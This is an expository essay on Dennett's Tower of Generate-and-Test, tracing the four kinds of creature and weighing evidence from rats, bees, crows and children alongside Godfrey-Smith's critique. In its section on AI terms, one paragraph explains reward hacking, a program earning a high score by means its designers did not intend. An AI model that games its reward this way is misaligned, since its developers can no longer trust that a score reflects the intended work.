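# Dennett's tower of generate-and-test, from Darwinian to Gregorian creatures

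## The four kinds of creature and the argument behind them

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) proposed the Tower of Generate-and-Test in the 1990s as a way to sort minds. It ranks creatures by how they arrive at actions that suit their circumstances. On every floor of the tower, something produces candidates and something else keeps those that pass a test. The floors differ in what the candidates are, where the testing takes place and how much harm a failure does. On the lowest floor, the candidates are whole organisms, and those that fail die. On the second, an animal tries out actions in the world and repeats the ones that brought a reward. A creature on the third floor rejects some actions before it performs any, and one on the fourth does this with words, tools and methods that others have worked out. Dennett named the four kinds, from the lowest floor to the highest,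 after Charles Darwin, the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher of science Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994), which began as a lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, describes the tower. Dennett repeated the description almost word for word in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). The argument behind the tower is twenty years older than these texts and concerns what form an explanation of intelligence must take.

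### Explaining intelligence without assuming it

*Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) starts from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. Valéry meant two parts of a single inventor. Dennett asks why the remark sounds so plausible when nobody has surveyed inventors to check it, and answers that it follows from a condition any adequate psychology must meet.

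Other social sciences do not have to meet that condition. Economists explain the law of supply and demand by assuming that people know what they want and charge what the market will bear. Political scientists assume that voters act on their beliefs. Both can leave it to psychologists to explain how creatures with beliefs and sensible aims come to exist. Psychologists have to answer that question themselves. If they explain intelligence by citing another intelligence, whether a Creator or a clever controller inside the head, they still have to explain that one.

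Dennett's essay *Skinner Skinned*, which appears beside a reprint of the 1974 paper in his collection *Brainstorms* (1978), shows how easily an explanation can assume the intelligence it is meant to explain. Skinner liked to mock a television cartoon in which a pin pricks a man's finger, impulses travel to a screen in his brain, and a little man there sees the flashes and pulls a lever that withdraws the hand. Explaining how the little man sees and decides would require another film, and that film would require another. Dennett thinks the same little man, the homunculus, hides in explanations that look respectable. For example, we might say that Tom is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes that Macy's is uptown. This works well as a prediction of Tom's behavior, but only if Tom can infer from his desire and belief that he should take that bus, and the psychologist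 was supposed to explain that ability.

Darwin had already dealt with a similar problem. Natural selection explains why wings suit flight without assuming that anyone wanted flight. Organisms vary, and some variants leave more offspring, so their traits become more common. The Law of Effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced and Skinner made the centre of his theory, explains behaviour in the same way. Roughly, the law is that animals repeat actions that led to reward. Dennett spells out the parallel with natural selection. The process starts with a large population of pairings between stimulus and response, most of them arbitrary. Certain events, called reinforcers, make some pairings more likely to recur. The others stop recurring, or "go extinct", and no step in the process requires understanding.

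Dennett thinks people should be materialists because they accept natural selection, rather than the other way round. He argues that we want an account of purpose that does not presuppose purpose, and that Darwin's is the only one anyone has found. That account happens to be materialistic, which he considers quite a good reason for being a materialist.

The behaviourists got into trouble by trying to explain everything with the Law of Effect. When animals turned out to learn things that nobody had rewarded them for learning, the behaviourists postulated a curiosity drive whose satisfaction could count as the missing reward. When a person did something clever and new, they presumed that the person had been rewarded for a relevantly similar response in the past. Dennett describes such fixes as begging small questions to avoid begging the big one. Many psychologists of the 1970s concluded that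 the law should be abandoned, but Dennett proposed to keep it and change where it operates.

### Moving the selecting environment inside the head

A creature that learns only by reward is handicapped because an action it has never performed has had no effect on the world, and so cannot have been reinforced. Yet people and monkeys often think of a good course of action and take it without having tried it before.

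To solve this, Dennett supposes that some creatures carry a second environment inside them. This inner environment is simply a box that takes in an event in the brain and puts out feedback. Mutations produce creatures with different boxes. Some boxes encourage actions that would be disastrous, others make no difference, and a few mostly reinforce potential actions that would have worked outside. Creatures lucky enough to have the last kind learn faster and risk less, so they leave more descendants. Natural selection, which usually favors organisms that suit their environment, here produces inner environments that suit the organism.

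Pain already stands in for death, since an animal that stops when something hurts need not die for its lineage to improve. The inner environment in turn stands in for pain. The psychologist Donald Campbell had already developed this idea of substitution, most fully in his essay "Evolutionary Epistemology" (1974). He described knowledge as a nested hierarchy of processes, each of which produces blind variations and keeps the variations that pass selection. Each higher process is a product of selection at the levels below it and spares the organism some of the selection it would otherwise undergo there. For example, an animal that can see a wall doesn't have to find it by bumping into it. Campbell's hierarchy has about ten levels, from simple locomotion to science, so it is longer than Dennett's, but it uses the same principle. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett acknowledges a similar cascade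 that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz described in 1973.

Against the objection that the box lets the little man back in, Dennett argues that he defined it only as an internal region that can affect and be affected by physical features of potential control circuits, without mentioning judgement or knowledge. Because the mechanism can sort only by physical features, he requires those features to correlate reliably with the job a given piece of wiring does in controlling behaviour. Where they do, he thinks it is fair to say the wiring has a content, and that maps, true beliefs and sound plans are all things of this sort. Ordinary conditioning depends on a similar regularity, because rewarding responses of one physical type would achieve nothing if they had no uniform effect in the world.

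Programmers in artificial intelligence had reached much the same arrangement from the opposite end. They begin with a task described in mental terms, such as understanding questions in English, and divide it among sub-programs that evaluate, remember or compare. These sub-programs are homunculi, each stupider than the whole. The programmers keep dividing them until the remaining tasks are so simple (pick the larger of two numbers) that a machine can do them. If the program then runs, it does so without any unexplained intelligence. A standard method in such programs was generate-and-test, in which a generator produces candidate solutions and a tester accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. Dennett says the tester is part of an inner environment.

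The 1974 paper makes the stronger claim that no learner can do without selection. Learning, in this argument, is self-redesign, in which a system gains a design it lacked before. The information that singles out the new design from all the possible others must come from somewhere. If all of it comes from outside, as when a programmer rewires the machine, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, as when a caterpillar becomes a moth, the system has not learned. Otherwise, the old design leaves the new one open, and the rest is settled by something undesigned, either chance inside the system or whatever happens to arrive from outside. These undesigned contributions will improve the system more often than luck would allow only if the old design can reject the bad ones. Learning therefore requires candidates to be generated and tested at some point.

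Dennett calls this argument intuitive and sketchy, and he concedes that it depends on two assumptions nobody can prove. One is Church's Thesis, roughly the claim that a computer could carry out any definite step-by-step procedure, and the other is that a complete psychology is possible. The argument also treats whatever comes from outside as fortuitous, which seems more troublesome. When a teacher tells a pupil once what will not work, the pupil receives something that is neither random nor selected through the pupil's own trials. Learning of this sort, in which the world shapes the change directly, is usually called instructive. Dennett mentions the example in a footnote as something that a full account must cover. He could answer that the pupil still has to decide which advice to believe, which is a kind of testing. The answer is fair, but it shows how modest the conclusion is. Every learning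 process could involve selection at one or more levels, as Dennett concludes, even if some things learned did not begin as one trial among many.

Dennett doubts Valéry's further claim that genius lies mainly in the chooser. Some generators seldom offer a bad idea, leaving the chooser little to do but approve, while others are erratic and need a severe editor. How much each contributes is an empirical matter and can vary continuously, a point that bears on the division of labour he later recommended between machines and people. A good generator, however, still needs explaining. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence on whom the 1974 paper draws heavily, had observed that generate-and-test is feeble unless the generator is already selective. Dennett replies that this selectivity is either innate or learned, and that in both cases it goes back to an earlier round of generating and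 testing.

He restated this using the image of a crane in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001), his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Blind search alone has almost no chance of finding a good design: he cites the writer William Poundstone's calculation that the chance of a monkey typing *Hamlet* by accident is 1 in 50 multiplied by itself 150,000 times. Search becomes productive because good designs, once found, are easy to keep and copy. Some of them also speed up the search for others, and he calls these cranes. The opposite of a crane is a skyhook, a miraculous gift that no search produced. On his account, a mind is a crane built out of cranes, and the floors of the tower are the main stages of its construction.

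### The four floors

Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor of Dennett's tower, do not learn. Mutation and recombination of genes generate organisms with different built-in behaviour, and the world they live in tests them. A creature whose fixed behaviour is wrong loses its life or its offspring, and any improvement appears only in later generations. Such behaviour can still be impressive. Beavers build dams over several months, driven partly by an aversion to the sound of running water. Dennett describes an experiment in which L. Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Beavers can learn a good deal, so they are not purely Darwinian creatures, but this response to a noise is a good example of Darwinian behaviour. The weakness of such behaviour is that natural selection fits organisms to past environments, as *Evolution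 Within the Body* points out, with no guarantee that it has fitted them to the present one.

Some organisms can adjust their behaviour through experience. Varying its behaviour gives a creature no advantage over one with fixed behaviour unless it can favour the better variants. Dennett therefore gives the Skinnerian creature built-in reinforcers, which raise or lower the probability of whatever it has just done. The generator is now the creature's own more or less blind sampling of actions, and the tester is the world's response as the reinforcers register it. Because the creature tests actions by performing them, an error can waste its time, injure it or kill it. Skinner himself insisted that this process takes over where inherited behaviour runs out, and that the capacity for it is itself inherited.

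Since the reinforcers come from the floor below, they can be wrong. Suppose an animal is born with them reversed, so that food discourages it and injury spurs it on. Its ability to learn could be intact, but it would reliably learn the wrong things and be doomed. Only natural selection, working on many such animals, keeps reinforcers roughly correct.

Dennett thought that psychologists after the 1970s had underrated how far Skinnerian learning can go. He grouped David Hume's associationism, Skinner's behaviourism and the connectionism of the 1990s (the study of artificial neural networks) as models of this one simple kind of learning, which he called ABC learning after their initials. A network that begins with nearly random connections, adjusted only by its history of reinforcement, can learn to make surprisingly fine discriminations.

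Because an early error may be fatal, a Popperian creature sorts its options before it acts. The generator produces candidate actions inside the creature. The tester, which is the inner environment of the 1974 paper, removes the worst of them. The creature loses only a little time when the tester rejects a bad action. The tester can still get the creature killed by passing a lethal action, and can also do less obvious harm by blocking good ones.

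Dennett warns against picturing the inner environment as a miniature copy of the world. His first illustration is the flight simulator, in which a pilot can find out which moves save the aircraft without risking anyone's life. The simulator shows the benefit of testing moves in advance, but it is a poor guide to the mechanism because it reproduces the cockpit so literally. An inner representation of a hot stove does not need to be hot. Dennett therefore adds a pilot who has only read a book explaining what to do in every contingency. The book is probably a weaker way to learn, but it is just as Popperian, and far better than trial and error in the air. Both methods provide accurate information about the world in a form that can stop an action beforehand. Such information may come from experience or be inherited from ancestors. Infants, for example, refuse to crawl out over a sheet of glass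 with a visible drop beneath it, even if they have never fallen. Counting any creature with such information as Popperian is a generous standard, and some philosophers want a stricter one.

The name "Popperian creatures" comes from a phrase of Popper's that Dennett was fond of, which says that the inner test "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Popper developed the idea in his 1977 Darwin Lecture at Cambridge, "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind", where he argued that an animal perishes with its mistaken expectations, while humans can criticize theirs. (The lecture cannot have been Dennett's source, since the 1974 paper already quotes the phrase.) Popper emphasized hypotheses that somebody has put into words and others can attack. Dennett applied the phrase to a much wider class of creatures, most of which never speak, and placed language one floor higher in the tower.

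Gregorian creatures occupy the fourth floor. Richard Gregory observed that a pair of scissors is both a product of intelligence and a source of it, since anyone who picks up the scissors can cut cloth quickly and safely without knowing how the design came about. He called the intelligence held in the scissors "potential" and the intelligence their user shows in making a good move "kinetic". Chimpanzees that fish for termites with a prepared stick gain something similar from the stick. Dennett notes that other groups of chimpanzees leave the same food untouched because none of them has discovered the technique.

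In Gregory's account, the most important tools are mind tools, especially words. A Gregorian creature takes these from its culture and uses them to generate and test ideas better. Someone with a map can think of routes that would not have occurred to a walker without one, and can also see that one of them ends at a cliff. Earlier people have already made many of the mistakes that shaped the tool, so its user doesn't have to repeat them. But mind tools can also do harm. In his 1992 Darwin College lecture, published in 1994, Dennett warns that it is always tempting to believe that mind tools which were bad for us would not have survived. Words and techniques spread because they are good at spreading, even if they are bad for us, and a faulty one can pass its faults on to everybody who borrows it.

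The lecture and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* add science as a further step, in which people use language to generate and test deliberately and with foresight. People have to be able to examine a mistake before they can learn from it, and events pass too quickly for that unless they have kept some record. The difficulty is what programmers call credit assignment, or working out which step in a long series was responsible for its success or failure. High-speed photography let scientists go back over rapid events at leisure, and Dennett thinks language did the same for thought. He remarks that chimpanzees may be shrewd judges of one another but never share their judgments. Scientists make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them.

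Each floor contains only some of the creatures on the floor below. All Gregorian creatures are Popperian, all Popperian creatures are Skinnerian, and all are products of natural selection. A human being flinches by instinct, learns habits from reward, imagines consequences and consults a timetable. Dennett calls the tower "outrageously oversimplified" but accepts this for the sake of an overview. He also denies that the floors mark distinct periods of evolutionary history. Different lineages probably took such steps unevenly, and the steps overlapped.

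### A worked example

An invented example shows how much it can matter where a creature's actions are tested. The creature has ten possible actions, of which one feeds it, two kill it and seven do nothing.

A Darwinian creature is born with one of the ten actions, picked at random, and can do nothing else, so it has a 10% chance of feeding. If the action is heritable, the descendants of a creature with the right one will all have it, but nine out of ten of the founding generation fail to feed.

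The Skinnerian creature tries untested actions in random order until one feeds it or kills it. The seven idle actions only delay the outcome, so they don't affect its odds of survival. It has a one in three chance of trying the feeding action before either of the two lethal ones.

A Popperian creature first screens its options. Suppose the screen removes each lethal action with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and never rejects the good one. In 81% of cases both lethal actions are removed and the creature is certain to feed. In 18% one remains, and the creature has an even chance of feeding. In the last 1% both remain, and the chance is one in three. The overall probability of feeding is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.003, or about 90%. More generally, if *q* is the chance that a lethal action slips through, the creature feeds with probability 1 − *q* + *q*²/3. A Gregorian creature has the same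 screen plus warnings from others who saw what happened. If these raise the screening probability from 0.9 to 0.99, it feeds about 99% of the time.

| Creature | Feeds | Dies of an action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Skinnerian | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Popperian | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Gregorian | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The middle column is perhaps the surprising one. Learning by trial more than triples a creature's chance of a meal, but also more than triples its chance of being killed by its own action, because the learner keeps trying until something happens. It takes that risk only once. If it finds the food, it can repeat the action for the rest of its life, provided that its reinforcers reward the right actions. A creature with reversed reinforcers would find the feeding action and avoid it from then on.

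The example favors the Popperian creature by assuming that its screen never rejects the good action. Without this assumption, the creature's 90% falls in proportion to how often the screen rejects that action. If the screen rejected the feeding action more than about 63% of the time, the creature would feed less often than the Skinnerian one, which screens nothing, though it would also be killed far less often. A screen is worth having only if it contains fairly good information, which was Dennett's point about the pilot's book.

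### Five terms from artificial intelligence

Engineers have built machines that resemble the creatures on each floor of Dennett's tower. Their closest equivalent to the Law of Effect is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions that scored well become more likely. A world model, which can be internal or attached, predicts what will follow from an action. In a passage Dennett quotes, John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve, explained that such a model lets a system predict the result of stepping off a cliff without doing it, and make moves now whose only value is to prepare a good move later.

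A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. It becomes a language-model agent when someone runs it in a loop in which it chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses again. External memory is anything the agent can store outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and read back later, such as notes, files or saved code. It can give the agent a record of its own steps, and credit assignment is hard without such a record.

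Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend. A program that does this resembles the animal whose reinforcers are reversed, because in both cases the learning works but the reward is wrong. The animal starves, and its faulty wiring disappears with it, but the program's training tests only the score, so it strengthens whatever the program did to get it.

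## How well rats, bees and crows fit the tower

In 1930, more than sixty years before Dennett described the tower, the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed that rats can learn without being rewarded. They ran hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-junctions once a day for 17 days and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, a second never found any, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

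The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. Those that never found any improved only slightly over the 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook plot of the results. The late-fed rats ran much like the unfed ones until their first meal on day 11. A companion figure, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, shows that from day 12 on they did as well as the rats that had eaten there from the start, even though by day 12 they had made only one rewarded run to the always-fed rats' eleven.

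If reward has to strengthen each correct turn, one meal should not improve the rats' performance as much as eleven. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout during their ten days without a reward and used it once they had a reason to. He called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) points out that the result casts doubt on Thorndike's law of effect, because reinforcement may matter less to learning than the behaviourists had supposed.

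The behaviourists' curiosity drive might explain why the unfed rats improved slightly, but not the sudden change on day 12. Satisfying curiosity would have strengthened the right turns from the start, so both unfed groups should have been making few errors before any food appeared.

Tolman argued against the theory that a rat is something like a telephone switchboard, connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes this analogy in its account of the period. Tolman proposed instead that the rat builds a cognitive map, an internal representation of where things are. A map would make the rat more than a Skinnerian creature, but not necessarily a Popperian one, because an animal can follow a map without comparing the routes on it.

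### Whether rats try out routes in advance

Rats at a junction often stop and look down one arm and then the other. Psychologists call this behaviour, which interested Tolman, vicarious trial and error. Brain recordings have since allowed researchers to study what happens during the pause. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers can work out from the pattern of firing which place the cells represent at any moment, and it may not be where the rat is standing.

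Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a choice point, the position represented by their place cells moved ahead of them, down one arm and then the other. In 2015 Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found place-cell sequences leading towards a reward through space the rats had not yet explored. If any nonhuman animal tests actions internally, recordings of the process might look like this.

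These recordings show that the rat's brain represents a path, but not that it evaluates where the path leads and rejects the worse option, as a Popperian tester would have to do. In 2025, Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported that while rats moved about open arenas with no junction to decide at, the represented position swept outwards to the left and right in regular alternation, several times a second. Some sweeps reached places where the animal could not go. A routine scan of the surroundings could therefore produce some of the sequences seen at a junction, even if the rat were not comparing its options.

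Tolman's best-known evidence for maps has also weakened. In his sunburst experiment of 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to food. When he blocked it and opened a fan of new paths, more than a third of the rats took one that pointed close to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis published in January 2026, found that the experiment replicates poorly and gives little evidence that rats take shortcuts. Latent learning does not depend on the sunburst result, but their finding weakens the stronger claim that rats can work out a route they have never run, which a Popperian reading of the rat most needs.

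### Learning that selects nothing

The late-fed rats also raise a difficulty for the theory behind the tower. They seem to have learned the layout just by walking through it, and it isn't obvious what they generated or tested. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) argues that a very common kind of animal learning does not work by generate-and-test.

He asks which mental abilities form a tower. By his definition, two abilities do if every species with the higher one also has the lower one. This can happen even though evolution branches. For example, the lower ability might appear early and the higher one might arise several times later, always in lineages that already have the lower one. The two abilities would then be nested even though the species differ a great deal.

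Between the Darwinian and Skinnerian floors he places the Humean creature, named after the philosopher David Hume, which learns that one perceived event predicts another. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. The standard example is Pavlov's dogs, which regularly heard a bell before their food arrived and came to respond to the bell as they already did to food.

A very simple arrangement of neurons can do this. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, but at first only A can make C fire. A responds to food, B responds to the bell, and C triggers salivation. When the bell and the food come together, B is active while A is making C fire. Connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger, so the link from B to C strengthens until the bell alone can make C fire. The pairing of bell and food sets the strength of the connection directly, without the animal trying several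 responses and keeping the best. This makes the learning instructive, whereas trial and error is selective.

Trial and error needs more machinery, because the animal must register what followed from its own action and adjust what it does next time. Godfrey-Smith considers an objection from the neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who thinks the line between the two kinds of learning should be redrawn. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, we could say it has learned to associate the experience of pressing with food, much as it might associate a bell with food. Godfrey-Smith answers that this association would give the rat no reason to press again. A purely Humean rat could only wait for a press to happen and then expect food. Conversely, an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones might still benefit from learning that one event follows another.

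Classical conditioning and learning by reward are also distributed differently among species. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Classical conditioning has been found almost everywhere among animals with a left and a right side, including the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and one report describes it in a sea anemone. Learning by reward is patchier. Bees, crabs and crickets have it, but the review lists no reports of it in spiders, wasps or any worm. If these gaps are real, the Humean creatures include all the Skinnerian ones and many others that can't learn by reward.

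They may not be real because, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges, an experimenter can use the wrong stimulus, and negative results are hard to publish. The nesting is therefore provisional. But the argument that conditioning is instructive doesn't depend on the nesting, and that is the argument relevant to Dennett's category of ABC learning, which covers both Hume's and Skinner's accounts of learning. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the category combines a process that works by selection with one that doesn't.

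Dennett can still say that selection comes first, because natural selection built the wiring that makes conditioning possible. Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection comes first overall, but on his account it first built "not more selection but something else". His account is compatible with the claim that every improvement in behaviour goes back to some process of generating and testing, but not with the picture of a tower in which each new floor is another such process.

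### Four branches above trial and error

Godfrey-Smith identifies several ways for an animal to become more sophisticated than a Skinnerian creature, and he sees no reason to think they come in a fixed order.

One is abstraction, and he calls the animals that take it Carnapian, after the logician Rudolf Carnap. A bee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre, yet bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects will apply the rule to a new pair of different sizes. They do so even when the object that looks most like the one they used to choose is now the smaller.

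Tolmanian creatures make maps. Godfrey-Smith thinks the discovery of place cells has vindicated Tolman's insight, and he sees signs of mapping well beyond rats. Octopuses forage on long, looping paths and reliably return home through turbulent water, often from a different direction. Honeybees find their way back after researchers have disrupted several of the simpler cues they might use. Specialists still dispute the bee evidence, and some think bees navigate by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled and by following familiar routes.

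Mimetic creatures copy others. Researchers have reported imitation in stingrays and in red-footed tortoises, which have no notable social life, and more controversially in octopuses. Pearlian creatures, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, reason about causes and understand that if they bring about a cause themselves, its effect will follow.

These abilities seem to come in different combinations. Godfrey-Smith tentatively suggests that bees can map, abstract and imitate in a fashion without a rich notion of cause, whereas octopuses may map and imitate but have little use for abstraction. He places the Popperian creature beyond these branches and thinks it might be built from one or several of them. He also allows that a single innovation could turn out to underlie several of them, which would restore part of the tower.

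### The wind, the fruit and the puzzle box

Godfrey-Smith uses an example to show how reasoning about causes differs from other learning. He takes it from the psychologist Alex Taylor, who adapted it from Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. An animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature can learn to expect fruit when it feels wind. A Skinnerian creature may one day shake a branch for no particular reason, get fruit and do it again. A Pearlian creature sees what the wind did and realizes that it could shake the branch itself, without first having done so by chance.

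In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) turned the example into an experiment with New Caledonian crows, which make sophisticated tools in the wild. They used a transparent box with six holes and a platform inside that held a piece of meat. A plastic block dropped through the correct hole would tip the platform, and the meat would slide out.

On observation trials the block rested on a ledge inside the box, with a second piece of meat wired to it. A crow that pulled at this meat knocked the block onto the platform by accident and got both pieces. On test trials the block lay on the ground in front of the box. A bird that understood what the block did would pick it up and drop it through the hole. Five crows had 100 trials of each type. They got the meat on every observation trial but never put the block into the box on a test trial. All five touched the block on early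 test trials, but none touched it in the last ten.

The crows were physically able to do it. Taylor and colleagues trained three other crows, first rewarding them for pushing the block off the ledge and then moving the block gradually further away until they had to lift it from the ground. All three learned the full sequence, after about 112 trials on average.

Sixteen of 22 children, all within two weeks of their second birthday, solved the same problem with a marble in place of the meat. One did so before seeing the block work, and the researchers left that child out of further analysis. The other 15 succeeded after an average of three or four observation trials and about three test trials. Of the 14 whose videos the researchers could analyse closely, five first tried a wrong hole and may have been using trial and error. Nine went straight to the correct hole, which a child choosing at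 random would do one time in six.

The contrast is striking, but the study tested only five birds and used only one box. The experimenter also encouraged the children to get the ball, though without telling them how. Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015), in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, called the conclusions premature on methodological and theoretical grounds. They also objected to how the study treated earlier work, some of which seemed to favour the crows. In a 2009 experiment led by Auguste von Bayern, crows that had pushed a platform down with their beaks went on to drop stones on it when it was out of reach.

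Taylor and colleagues had already tried to explain this result by pointing out that von Bayern's crows had felt their own beaks move the platform, while the crows at the puzzle box only saw one object move another. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reports a later experiment in which such crows could choose which object to drop and showed no preference for ones heavy enough to work. They seem to have understood that something must touch the platform but not that it must strike with enough force.

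The same birds seem to do much better at planning. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), crows watched someone set up one of several devices and later chose an object to take to it. Three of the four birds tested changed their choice according to which device they had seen. Only four of nine had passed the initial training, so the sample is again small. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern and colleagues gave eight untrained crows pieces that were too short to reach food. Four joined pieces to make a tool that was long enough, and one of them built tools of three and four pieces. The researchers think direct reinforcement cannot explain this, but they consider internal simulation only a possibility.

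Taylor, who led the puzzle-box experiment, is more confident. He cites a 2019 study as clear evidence that New Caledonian crows can plan solutions to tool problems by mental simulation. If he is right about both studies, the crow can test actions internally but cannot turn a cause it has only watched into an action of its own. Godfrey-Smith suggested that causal reasoning is a natural path to Popperian testing but allowed that there could be others, and the crow may have taken one of those.

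Another possibility is that the puzzle box didn't suit the birds. Taylor's review gives several cases in which animals failed one test of an ability and passed another. For example, New Caledonian crows seemed unable to simulate pulling on a string but did well on the later planning tasks. Failure with a single apparatus is therefore weak evidence about which floor a species occupies.

### What copying adds

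Dennett put learning from others at the top of the tower, but imitation in tortoises and stingrays suggests that it is much more widespread than Popperian testing and could evolve without it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much social learning is ordinary associative learning in a social setting, in animals that happen to pay special attention to one another. If so, Godfrey-Smith notes, treating mimetic creatures as a separate kind would be misleading.

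The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1989 that copying can spread through a population without making it better off. His model contains learners, who lose some fitness through trial and error, and copiers, who avoid that loss by imitating others blindly. The environment changes from time to time, and the right behaviour changes with it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this result arises. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and learning uses up 3. A learner always finds the right behaviour, so it ends up with 7. A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation, and there is a 10% chance that the environment has changed since then. A rare copier in a population of learners is therefore right 90% of the time and averages 9 points, so copiers multiply.

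As they do, more and more of them copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be several generations out of date. If *p* is the share of copiers and *q* is the chance that a copier does the right thing, then

*q* = 0.9 × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*].

Copiers stop spreading when they earn 7, the same as learners, which happens when *q* is 0.7. Solving for *p* gives about 0.74, so roughly three-quarters of the population will be copiers. The average creature then earns 7, just as it did when everyone was a learner. The first copiers earned more than learners, but this advantage disappeared as copying spread. The same result holds generally in this model, because both types must earn the same amount at equilibrium and learners' earnings don't depend on how many copiers there are.

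Rogers's result is compatible with Dennett's account, because Gregorian creatures do more than copy blindly. But it shows that access to other people's solutions raises average fitness only when combined with something else, such as copying those who are visibly successful, or checking and improving what one has copied. The combined effect can be enormous. Godfrey-Smith notes that Tomasello attributes much of human cognitive change to sophisticated imitation.

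### Two criteria for a Popperian creature

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett counted mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates as Popperian creatures, which occupy the third floor of his tower. He used a lenient standard, under which a creature qualifies if it doesn't produce new behaviour completely blindly.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dennett "mishandles his own hierarchy" here. If some filtering of actions by experience is enough to make an animal Popperian, then classical conditioning is enough. Suppose an animal has learned that a certain smell comes before a predator, and freezes at that smell. Experience has filtered its behaviour by keeping it from walking on, but the animal has not considered walking on and rejected the idea because of what would follow. If such filtering is enough, a Humean creature would count as Popperian without having passed through the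 Skinnerian floor.

His strict criterion requires a creature to work out internally what would happen if it did a certain thing, and to choose on that basis. Without such an assessment, he argues, the mechanism no longer works by variation and selection, which all the floors were supposed to share. He is sure only that people meet this standard, but he thinks some mammals and birds might.

The animals discussed so far sort very differently under the two criteria.

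| Animal | Learns associations | Learns by reward | Popperian, lenient criterion | Popperian, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | Yes | Not reported | Yes, if conditioning is enough | No evidence |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggestive brain recordings |
| New Caledonian crow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some evidence from planning tasks |
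| Two-year-old child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A conditioned fear may protect a creature from a fatal mistake as well as a careful forecast does, since either can stop the action in time. The lenient criterion may therefore be enough for an account of survival. The difference between the criteria matters when the situation is new. A conditioned aversion can block an action only when some cue that has gone with harm before is present. A creature that works out consequences could reject an action that neither it nor its ancestors ever encountered, provided that its internal model was accurate enough. Dennett introduced the inner environment to explain how creatures hit on good actions they have never tried, so the strict criterion seems closer to his original purpose.

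Dennett's *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) answered a related criticism from the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck. She had asked how evolution could get from one floor to the next by small steps, particularly from the Skinnerian to the Popperian. Dennett admitted he had skimped on this. He described all four creatures as deliberate oversimplifications, "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". They specify what each kind of mind must be able to do, with only hints of how it does it.

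He then sketched what might lie between the two floors. In rudimentary Popperian creatures, he suggested, each available option arouses an immediate feeling, such as that it smells wrong, and the creature ranks its options by these feelings. His example was the Garcia effect, in which a rat that has once fallen ill after eating something avoids the taste from then on. A more thoroughly Skinnerian animal would need several bad experiences to learn the same lesson. Dennett asked whether this makes the rat Popperian and didn't quite answer. He said the rat has an improvement that serves a Popperian purpose but is easy to trick because it relies so mindlessly on one association. He regarded the mechanism as a simple substitute for a model that involves more understanding.

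People also have such reactions. Dennett mentions thinkers who avoid any hypothesis that seems teleological without first examining it. He thinks that learning to tolerate this distaste long enough to test the idea may be the main ingredient in becoming a creative thinker.

Gut reactions are plausible intermediates, and they make the change from one floor to the next look more gradual. But the example also shows how uncertain the order of the floors is. *C. elegans* avoids food that has made it sick, and researchers have compared this to the Garcia effect. Godfrey-Smith wonders whether the worm has merely associated a taste with feeling unwell, which would be classical conditioning. Gut reactions, which Dennett places between the Skinnerian and Popperian floors, could then belong below both. We can only place them by finding out how the mechanism works, which Dennett deliberately leaves open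 in his caricatures.

### What survives as a ladder

The order of the tower's lower floors holds up fairly well. All animals are products of natural selection, many learn associations, and a smaller number, apparently all within that second group, also learn by reward. New reports of learning in spiders or worms would change which animals belong to each group, but not necessarily the order. A well-tested species that learned by reward but could not form associations would contradict the order, but nobody seems to have found one.

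There is little evidence that the higher floors of the tower follow a single order. A creature that works out consequences probably also learns by reward, but it is unclear what else it needs. Causal reasoning looked like the most natural candidate, yet the crow may lack it. Imitation also occurs below the top floor. Only the full Gregorian set of words and other mind tools still looks like a late addition, since humans alone have it in anything like a developed form.

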